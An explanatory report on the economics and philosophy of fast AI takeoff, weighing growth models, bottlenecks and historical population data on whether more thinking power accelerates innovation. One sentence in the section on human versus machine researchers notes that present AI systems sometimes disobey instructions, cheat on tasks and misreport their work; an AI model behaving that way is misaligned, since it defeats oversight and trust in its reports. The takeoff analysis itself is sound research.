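# Does More Thinking Power Mean Faster Innovation? The Evidence and What It Implies for Fast AI Takeoff

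## The claim that more thinking power means faster innovation

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who forecast a fast takeoff expect that period to last months or a few years. Their forecasts rest on an older, more general idea that the pace of innovation depends on how much thinking goes into research. On this view, a problem should be solved sooner if more people work on it, if abler people do, or if they have better computers. If AI systems can do some of that thinking, they should speed up innovation too, including in AI itself.

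Economists, historians, psychologists and AI companies have collected a good deal of evidence on whether more thinking power speeds up innovation. Much of it concerns people, and some of it doesn't bear on the claim that a fast takeoff depends on. In this report, "cognitive resources" means the number of minds doing research, their ability and speed, and the computing power that assists or replaces them.

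The argument for a fast takeoff describes a feedback loop. More cognitive resources speed up innovation, including innovation in AI. Better AI systems then add to cognitive resources, since they can do more of the research or do it more cheaply. These resources go back into AI research, and the gains compound. If the loop accelerates AI progress by a large factor, the result is an intelligence explosion.

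### Good's argument and the assumption inside it

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop when there was hardly any AI. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine able to design a better one, and expected people then to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. In the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

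Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply a series of machines, each better than its designer, but not how much better each one is or how long each step takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore reframed the question as one of growth rates, asking how much intelligence is gained by using existing intelligence to produce more.

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the premise that Good had left unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He thought it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one 10% more intelligent again, and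 so on, and after 49 generations the latest machine is a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began the series. Now take Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. The 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine still designs a better machine, just as Good argued, but the series never gets more than about 21% above its human starting point. (All this presupposes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers assumed one for the sake of argument, and admitted that on a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, the argument can fail.)

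His evidence for the thesis was thin. He observed that Alan Turing's design capacity was only a little greater than an average person's, yet that difference was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections, both of which seem right. The first is that this is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

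Chalmers did not regard the matter as settled. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, he wrote that the success of his case may depend largely on the thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also passed on a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences had suggested. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not obviously produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the brain sets a limit somewhere. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish his conclusion, which also requires designing AI to differ from teaching in some relevant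 way.

Even a true proportionality thesis would leave the speed of the process open. Chalmers stipulated that "soon after" meant within decades, and he got quicker steps only by adding the premise that the new systems would run on much faster hardware. Compounding on its own can be leisurely: as Thorstad notes, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out what the delay does to the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and shows that capability cannot shoot up to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. (He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The models stop matching reality before that point.)

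Writers also differ over what counts as fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the definitions that Thorstad quotes, called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years. Most current forecasts of a fast takeoff would be moderate by his definitions.

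### Number, quality, speed and hardware

The word "intelligence" in these arguments covers several things that can grow separately: the number of minds in a research effort, their quality, their speed, and the amount of computing hardware. Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines get faster but not smarter, and from a population explosion, in which they only become more numerous. In his example of a speed explosion, human-level AI systems, which need not be smarter than a good human engineer, design computer chips, and chip speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with the whole infinite series taking four years.

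Speed and numbers alone might take AI a long way. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. It would be far more capable than any human, even if its basic methods of thought were no better than ours.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper whose writers include academics and researchers at several AI companies, Chan, Winter and colleagues allow that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Studies of population growth test the effect of numbers, while studies of test scores test the effect of quality, so a strong result in one may not mean much for the other. The distinction also matters for models of AI progress. Ord observes that many recent ones measure progress by efficiency, so halving the computing power an AI worker needs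 lets the same chips run twice as many workers of unchanged ability. He calls the outcome a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence.

Hardware is unusual because companies can turn it into the other resources, including researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's day. It also assumes that a future AI system of expert ability would need no more computing power to run than present systems do, and nobody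 knows whether that is true. AI research also needs chips to train new models and test ideas, and chips used for that can't run AI researchers at the same time.

### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Economists express the strength of a relation like this as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by one percent and everything else stays the same.

Suppose ten pickers in a strawberry field bring in 100 kilos an hour. If the farmer doubles the crew to twenty, they bring in only 141 kilos an hour, because they get in each other's way and search the same rows. Each added picker contributes less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns. The elasticity of the harvest with respect to pickers is about one half, so 1% more pickers bring in roughly 0.5% more fruit. By the afternoon, the fruit within easy reach is gone and ten pickers bring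 in only 50 kilos an hour. The farmer now needs forty pickers to bring in 100.

Research suffers from two problems, which Ord describes using economists' terms. A stepping-on-toes effect occurs when many researchers work at the same time and duplicate each other's efforts, and a fishing-out effect occurs when later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones.

Now suppose the farmer pays her pickers in strawberries, so a larger harvest lets her hire a larger crew. Picking then speeds up or slows down depending on whether the crew grows faster than the field thins out. AI research would have the same feedback loop if AI systems did the work, because each discovery would enlarge the workforce looking for the next one. Growth economists model these two opposing effects with an equation called the idea production function, and summarize the outcome in one number, the returns to research effort,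 or r.

### What a fast takeoff needs

People easily confuse three claims of different strength. The weakest is that more cognitive resources bring more innovation if nothing else changes. This can be true even while innovation slows, because the problems also get harder. A stronger claim is that added resources have a large enough effect to offset this growing difficulty. The strongest is that they can do so even if other inputs to research, such as chips, data, laboratories and calendar time, stay fixed.

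A fast takeoff requires more than a positive relation between thinking power and innovation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition. It depends on how much the rate of new improvements changes when the level of AI technology rises by 1% while the human researchers and chips stay constant. The change includes every effect of the rise, including the greater difficulty of finding further improvements. If the rate rises by less than 1%, percentage growth slows as the technology advances and the feedback loop dies out. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is steady, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates without outside help. More thinking can help research in all three cases, so proof that it helps does not show which one holds. Cunningham and colleagues criticize Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. Their own rough calculation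 suggests that the feedback in AI research is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a vastly larger AI workforce might bring large speed-ups, since progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. They are probably right about the slowdown, which is good evidence that more thinking power speeds up innovation, but weak evidence about how much adding researchers would help. A restaurant that lost nine of its ten cooks would serve far fewer dinners, but hiring ninety more cooks for the same stove would not let it serve ten times as many.

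The stove is a bottleneck, an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow, because they cannot replace it. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of a process in which nine tenths of the work can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all. The whole process becomes at most ten times faster, since a ten-hour job would still take an hour. Thorstad treats this as a reason for scepticism. It is a reason to doubt unlimited growth, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which most people would consider a fast takeoff. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the size of the part that cannot speed up, and nobody has measured that part well for AI research. Chan and colleagues name several candidates: experiments that need chips, scarce training data, tasks that AI cannot do, and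 training runs that can last three months or more. They think automation could overcome all of these, but they describe the evidence as mixed and in some cases indirect.

Fixed inputs matter so much here because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. A takeoff of a few months would have to run largely on existing chips. Writers call a takeoff driven only by better algorithms, data and code a software intelligence explosion. The history of AI is not a clean test of this idea, because research and computing power grew together. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, in estimates from that period, some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips.

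### From human researchers to machines

Most of the long-run evidence is about human researchers, so it could lead us to underestimate or overestimate how much AI would speed up innovation. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, and no one can duplicate a good one. A company can copy a trained AI system as often as its chips allow, run it faster than a person thinks, and put an improved version to work almost at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the work, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI research workforce by a hundred within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. History is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a research workforce can expand. It is a better guide to how quickly problems get harder because, as Thorstad argues, the easiest ideas get used up first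 no matter who does the research. He grants one partial exception, since human researchers struggle to master the growing stock of knowledge and machines are good at that. But AI systems may also lack skills that every competent human researcher has, and making more copies of a system would not supply them. Present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced people solve in hours or days.

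## What growth theory requires for progress to accelerate

The idea production function, which weighs extra research effort against harder problems, gives the growth rate of technology (A) from research effort (S):

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Effort usually means the number of researchers, or research spending divided by wages. Technology can mean total factor productivity (an economy's output per combined unit of labour and capital) or something narrower, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale.

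The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, researchers never get in each other's way, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only 52%, and it takes more than three times as many researchers to double it. (The strawberry pickers had a λ of one half.)

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of technology lowers the growth rate from the same research effort by 19% if β is 0.3, and by 56% if β is 1.2. Existing knowledge can still help researchers when β is positive. With a β of 0.3, doubling the level of technology lets the same research effort add 62% more technology each year. The percentage gain is still smaller, because that addition is measured against twice as much existing technology.

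### Romer and Jones

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989, final version 1990) in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0. With those values, a research staff of constant size produces constant percentage growth forever, and doubling the staff permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer called unbounded growth more like an assumption of his model than a result of it. He saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out, but added that theory could not determine whether they ever would.

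The evidence soon went against him. Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in industrialized countries had grown exponentially without a matching rise in economic growth rates. Jones's alternative, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), amounts to making β positive. A constant research staff then produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires a staff that keeps expanding.

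Technology grows at a steady rate when the gains from extra research effort exactly offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. This happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. In the long run, technology therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1.2, r is 0.5, so research effort that grows by 4% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year.

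The two models predict different results if a country doubles its research staff once. In Romer's model, growth is permanently faster. In Jones's, growth jumps and then falls back to its old rate as the problems get harder, but technology stays at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. If r is 0.5, it eventually ends up 41% higher. In Jones's model, a single large addition of AI researchers would also have a large but temporary effect on growth, unless it led to further additions.

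*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young 1995) offers a rival explanation for why growth has not accelerated. It argues that a larger market brings a greater variety of products, each of which needs its own research to keep improving. The extra researchers spread out over more products, so overall growth does not rise. If this explanation is partly right, economy-wide figures exaggerate how quickly ideas get harder to find within a single line of research. AI companies concentrate on a few general systems, so they might face a lower β than those figures suggest.

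### When technology supplies the researchers

In Jones's model, research effort grows for outside reasons, chiefly because the population does. AI could make it grow for an inside reason, since better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. (Michael Kremer's model of population history has a similar loop, in which better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas.)

To see what the loop does, suppose that effort grows in exact proportion to technology. A can then stand in for S, and the equation becomes:

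growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of technology doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes problems harder, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, base their analysis on the same balance between feedback and diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues give the same condition in a form that is easier to compare with data.

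The table shows three loops in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of technology takes 12 months. They differ only in β.

| β | r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 12, 9.7, 7.9 | 4 years 8 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 12, 18.2, 27.6 | about 122 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion, their sum is finite, about 64 months, so in theory technology would double infinitely many times within that period. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 52% longer than the one before. Progress keeps slowing down even though the AI systems in that row do useful research and each generation is better than the last.

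Even a reliable value of r would not determine how fast progress accelerates, because that depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.15, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take only 10% less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings would take about ten years instead of five and a half.

The threshold of 1 also depends on how one measures technology. It applies when doubling A doubles research effort. If doubling A raised effort by only 41%, because some of the progress did nothing to make AI researchers cheaper or better, r would have to exceed 2 before growth accelerated. We therefore can't tell whether AI will have an intelligence explosion by comparing an r estimated from economy-wide productivity with 1, because doubling total factor productivity is not the same as doubling the AI workforce.

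### A burst of progress without acceleration

Even if r is below 1, there may be a large jump in progress before the loop is running. The condition on r concerns whether progress keeps accelerating after that. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

If automation multiplies research effort a hundredfold at once in the slowest loop in the table, where r is 0.5, and λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises about sixteenfold. The first doubling then takes 23 days instead of 12 months. Each later doubling takes 52% longer than the last, as before. Technology still grows a hundredfold in about 22 months, by which time the problems have become so hard that the next doubling takes a year again. Without the jump in research effort, the same gain would have taken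 nearly 29 years. By the definitions used here, this is a fast takeoff, or at least a large part of one, even though growth slows steadily after the initial jump.

The example assumes that a hundred times as many researchers means a hundred times as much research effort, which fixed equipment may well prevent.

### Why the infinite limit is not physical

No real technology could follow the top row of the table to its end. The eighth doubling would take less than three months, which is shorter than some current training runs, and the thirtieth would take less than a day. The efficiency of AI software has a ceiling, because every program needs at least some operations and a fixed stock of chips can perform only so many per second. Nobody knows where that ceiling is.

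Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two meanings of "singularity". In one, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In the other, output becomes infinite by a definite date. A fast takeoff could happen without either, as long as acceleration, or a burst like the one above, lasts for enough doublings to matter. Ten doublings at the pace in the top row would make technology a thousand times better in under five years.

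It is harder to say how soon practical limits would interfere. Training time looks like an early limit, since a company can hardly double the quality of its software every month if each new model takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient, so later systems might take less time to train. This reply is reasonable as long as companies use the efficiency gains to train faster, but they have often used them to train larger models instead.

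### Research with fixed equipment

So far effort has been a single quantity. In practice it combines thinking with equipment, and in a software intelligence explosion the equipment, mostly chips, stays fixed. Economists describe such combinations with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With research labour L (human or artificial), equipment K and equal weights, it reads:

effective effort = [½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

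The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Above 1, researchers could make progress without any equipment. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 2/(1/L + 1/K). Starting with one unit of each input, ten times the labour gives 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.8 times the effective effort. A hundred times the labour gives 1.98 times the effective effort, and the multiple approaches 2 as labour grows without limit.

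| σ | Effective effort with ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

With σ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise the growth rate by about half, which would be a useful gain but not an explosion.

The right-hand column is far more sensitive to σ than the middle one. As σ rises from 0.8 to 1, the effect of ten times the labour barely changes, but the sixteenfold ceiling disappears. This makes the ceiling hard to estimate from past data, because past changes in the mix of labour and equipment were moderate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), economists who model AI-driven growth have mostly put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, while direct estimates for labour and computing power in AI research range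 from no substitution to easy substitution.

Fixed equipment also weakens the loop. In the example with σ at 0.5, when labour and equipment are equal, 1% more labour raises effective effort by 0.5%. This halves the effective r, which for the fastest loop in the earlier table falls from 2 to 1, the borderline for acceleration. By the time the AI workforce has grown tenfold, 1% more labour raises effective effort by only 0.09%, and that loop's effective r is 0.18. A loop that initially passes the test for acceleration can therefore soon fail it.

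Software progress can avoid this limit if it also makes the equipment more productive. If a better algorithm lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, K doubles in the formula even though nobody has bought more hardware. If labour and equipment both grew in step with technology, the original r would apply again. Much of the disagreement over a software intelligence explosion is therefore about whether efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments as quickly as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers.

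### Research tasks that only people can do

People, as well as chips, may be a bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues model research as a long series of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. If automation stops at some point while machines keep getting more plentiful, the remaining human tasks eventually limit how fast research can go. In that case, if β is positive, automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

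The level can rise a great deal, however, because researchers freed from the automated tasks can concentrate on the others. In Tadepalli's version of the model, where the machines are AI systems, unlimited AI labour multiplies the research that people could do alone by at most 1/s^(1/(1−σ)), where s is the human share of tasks. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and tasks cannot replace each other at all, the ceiling is a tenfold increase, as in Thorstad's example of the process that is nine-tenths automated. With the same share and a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is a hundredfold increase, because abundant automated work makes up for some of the scarcity in the rest.

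The hundredfold figure is probably too high for a real laboratory. It holds only if every researcher is equally good at whatever tasks remain, but an engineer whose coding is now done by AI may not be very good at choosing research directions.

Aghion and colleagues also work out what happens if automation never stops. Suppose machines take over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks left to humans then halves about every six and a half years, so a research staff of constant size has more and more people for each task it still does. This affects growth much as an expanding research staff would, which by Jones's reasoning supports faster growth but not accelerating growth.

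For progress to accelerate, automation has to speed up as technology improves. Tadepalli models this link and finds that progress can accelerate indefinitely, even if some tasks always remain human, as long as better technology raises the amount of AI labour the same chips provide and shrinks the human share of tasks, both fast enough. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, each doubling of technology must yield at least 41% more AI labour from the same chips and remove at least 16% of the tasks that still need people. If the human share hardly shrinks, the remaining human tasks limit progress even when AI labour is abundant. Automating more tasks without getting more AI labour from each chip doesn't help either, because the same chips then have to cover more work. His model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it shows only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking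 quickly enough.

Some results set weaker conditions for an explosion. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ is 1 instead of below 1, automating half the tasks in research and half the tasks in ordinary production may be enough to cause one, given the right values for the other parameters. In this case the economy also builds more machines as it grows, which takes time, so this would not produce a takeoff within months on existing chips.

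Others are less favorable to acceleration. Like Thorstad, Aghion and colleagues expect the easiest ideas to run out even if research is fully automated. In their terms, AI might improve the fishermen without adding fish to the pond. Incentives are another problem. If machines do the first step of each innovation instantly but people must still do the second, every new product becomes obsolete almost as soon as it appears, so firms have no reason to pay for the human step.

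Their favourite cautionary example is the computer. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 calculated about a hundred billion times faster than a British codebreaking machine of 1943, yet economic growth did not accelerate over that period. They argue that other essential inputs, which were much harder to improve, held growth back. The example shows that enormous progress in one input can leave total output almost unchanged. We can learn less from it about systems that can also write the programs, design the experiments and interpret the results, because fast arithmetic left those tasks to people.

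### What theory cannot settle

There is little dispute about this algebra. The disagreement is about the values of λ, β and σ, which can only come from measurement.

Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate r from two growth rates. Over a period in which effort and technology both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. A field that improved by 30% a year while its research effort grew by 20% a year would have an r of about 1.5. But this calculation cannot separate λ from β, since a field with little duplication and problems that get harder quickly can show the same growth rates as one with a lot of duplication and problems that get harder slowly. If an automated workforce suddenly increased effort a hundredfold, the first field would respond far more strongly.

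These values may also change. Economists estimate them from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year or, in recent AI, doubled or tripled. A fast takeoff would multiply effort a hundredfold or more within a short time. Millions of copies of one AI system might all have the same idea at the same time, which would lower λ. Or they might share results so well that they duplicate less work than people do, which would raise it. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) treated the unknown shape of the function relating research effort to new ideas as a basic reason why future growth is uncertain, and gave the replacement of workers by AI as their example.

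Cunningham and colleagues think r is likely to change over time, and expect this to produce what they call growth spurts. Some improvements have a low limit. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many AI engineers work on it. Other improvements stop mattering because another part of the process comes to use most of the resources. Suppose that training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can only improve the second. At first, progress on that stage noticeably reduces the total computing power needed. Once the second stage needs almost none, the total has halved, and further work on that stage achieves next to nothing. An observer who measured r during the spurt would find a high value and might expect an explosion. Whether AI research would stall after one doubling or after ten depends on how many such stages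 AI can improve, and no growth model includes that information.

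## Population size and the pace of invention

The values of λ and β in growth theory have to be measured, and the longest record of thinking power is the size of the human population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used a million years of that record to test whether more people bring faster invention.

### Kremer's model

In Kremer's model, a plough takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone within reach can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. In the idea production function, this means counting everybody as a researcher and setting λ to 1 and β to 0.

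The next step comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less food than the last. Populations grow when income per head is above a certain level and shrink when it is below, so each level of technology supports one population size. If a third of output is due to land and the rest to labour, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people, and a doubling feeds eight times as many. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this step by comparing countries before industrialization. They found that better technology had given countries larger populations but had not made them lastingly richer.

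Put the two steps together and population growth becomes proportional to population:

growth rate of P = g × P / (1 − α)

Here P is population, g is the inventiveness of the average person and α is the exponent on labour, two thirds in the example. Each doubling of population takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, like chip speed in Chalmers's example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like this to historical population figures. They dated the infinite population to Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

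### A million years of population figures

The table gives some of the estimates Kremer used. If population growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would show the same number in every row.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth rate (%) divided by population in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4 |
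| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

Kremer found that, across 37 periods, population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. If technology had improved at a pace independent of population size, population size and growth should have been unrelated. The result hardly changed when he excluded data from before 200 BC.

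The last column of the table supports the model less well. From AD 1 to 1960 the ratios shown stay within a factor of about two, but in 5000 BC the ratio was ten times what it was in 1960. This barely affects the regression, because all the ancient growth rates are close to zero in absolute terms. Kremer found this reassuring, since even a large proportional error in such a small number is a small absolute error. But it also means that the ancient figures are little help in determining the shape of the relation.

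He considered the possibility that technology speeds up its own growth and that population grows only as a result. To fit the historical data without any effect of population, each doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology had about doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate had not risen by anything close to that much. This rules out one rival explanation, but something else that grew along with population, such as trade or the spread of writing, may also have contributed to faster technological growth.

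### Why the pattern broke after 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Kremer could explain the slowdown with one realistic change to his model. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to the number the land can feed, but there is a limit to how fast real populations can grow. As invention speeds up, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, and income per head rises. Once parents are rich enough, they have fewer children, perhaps because their time has become more valuable or because they spend more on educating each child.

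So better technology stopped leading to more people. A larger population may still speed up invention as much as it ever did, but population growth no longer measures that effect. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain how growth in world output could accelerate over the last 10,000 years while income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. The feedback loop between technology and population continued as long as extra output led to more people. After that, much of the extra output raised living standards instead.

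AI could restore the feedback loop between technology and the number of inventors, which makes a study of prehistoric farmers relevant to arguments about takeoff. But the farmers' loop could accelerate more easily than the AI loop can. In Kremer's model, doubling technology brings eight times as many inventors, so growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than a third of β. This means r only has to exceed one third, while in the AI loop it has to exceed 1.

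Take the slowest of the three loops in the section on growth theory, with λ at 0.6 and β at 1.2. There, each doubling of technology took 52% longer than the last. In Kremer's world, with the same λ and β, each doubling of population would make population grow about 15% faster. Even a perfect record of accelerating population growth would therefore leave open whether AI research could accelerate. (The comparison is rough, because the productivity of farmland and the efficiency of algorithms are different measures of technology.)

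Kremer's own figures imply a higher r, of 2. He combined the historical pattern with modern growth, assuming that technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. A λ above 1 means that each person is more inventive in a larger population, for example because people can specialize. However, this calculation treats the entire population as research effort. The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, so an r based on researchers would be lower.

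### How much of the record is guesswork

Garfinkel (2020) reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the figures Kremer used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman).

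Errors in the population estimates can change whether growth appears to accelerate. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, so growth appears to accelerate. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the first rate would be 0.042% and the second 0.034%, so growth would have slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, because HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for AD 1.

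Kremer had two answers to concerns about his data. The first was that random errors would work against his finding, since underestimating population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. That is correct, but a guess that fills in several thousand years is not a random error. The second was that three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. This support is weaker than it looks because the estimates are not independent, as Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures, which helps explain why the estimates rarely differ by more than 30%.

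Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and that a one-off transition fits at least as well. He found that the best-grounded datasets are weakly in tension with Kremer's hypothesis. He also suspects, from what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, that the model exaggerates how much of premodern growth came from invention.

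If growth did not accelerate steadily, it may have moved in a few jumps. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) describes history as a few separate modes of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before, with the great economic revolutions marking the shift to a new mode. Garfinkel calls this the neatest alternative to Kremer. In the discussion of his review, he explained that the alternative he finds most likely is messier, with growth in each era following no simple pattern but its rate staying below a rough ceiling.

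Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft, replied to Garfinkel that when data are unreliable, we should fall back on what we would have believed without them. He thought this favoured continuous acceleration, since three separate exponential curves need more parameters than one accelerating curve. He added that the three curves fit badly after 1500, where the data are better, because the growth rate kept rising. The second argument is stronger, because the number of parameters is weak evidence when there are independent reasons to think that farming and industry changed how economies grow.

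### Roodman's curve through 12,000 years

Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve with more care than anyone before him. He used gross world product, the total output of the world economy, because he thought it a better indicator than population of the capacity to innovate. His model also lets history go differently by chance, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all the later ones. In simplified form it reads:

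growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output at a finite date. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that evidence against exact proportionality is irrelevant, because a B of one half also leads to a singularity.

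For the period from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the world economy would raise its growth rate by about 46%. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. When he raised or lowered all the past figures, changing the oldest most, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. This test covers estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but not the possibility that someone made up the path between estimates.

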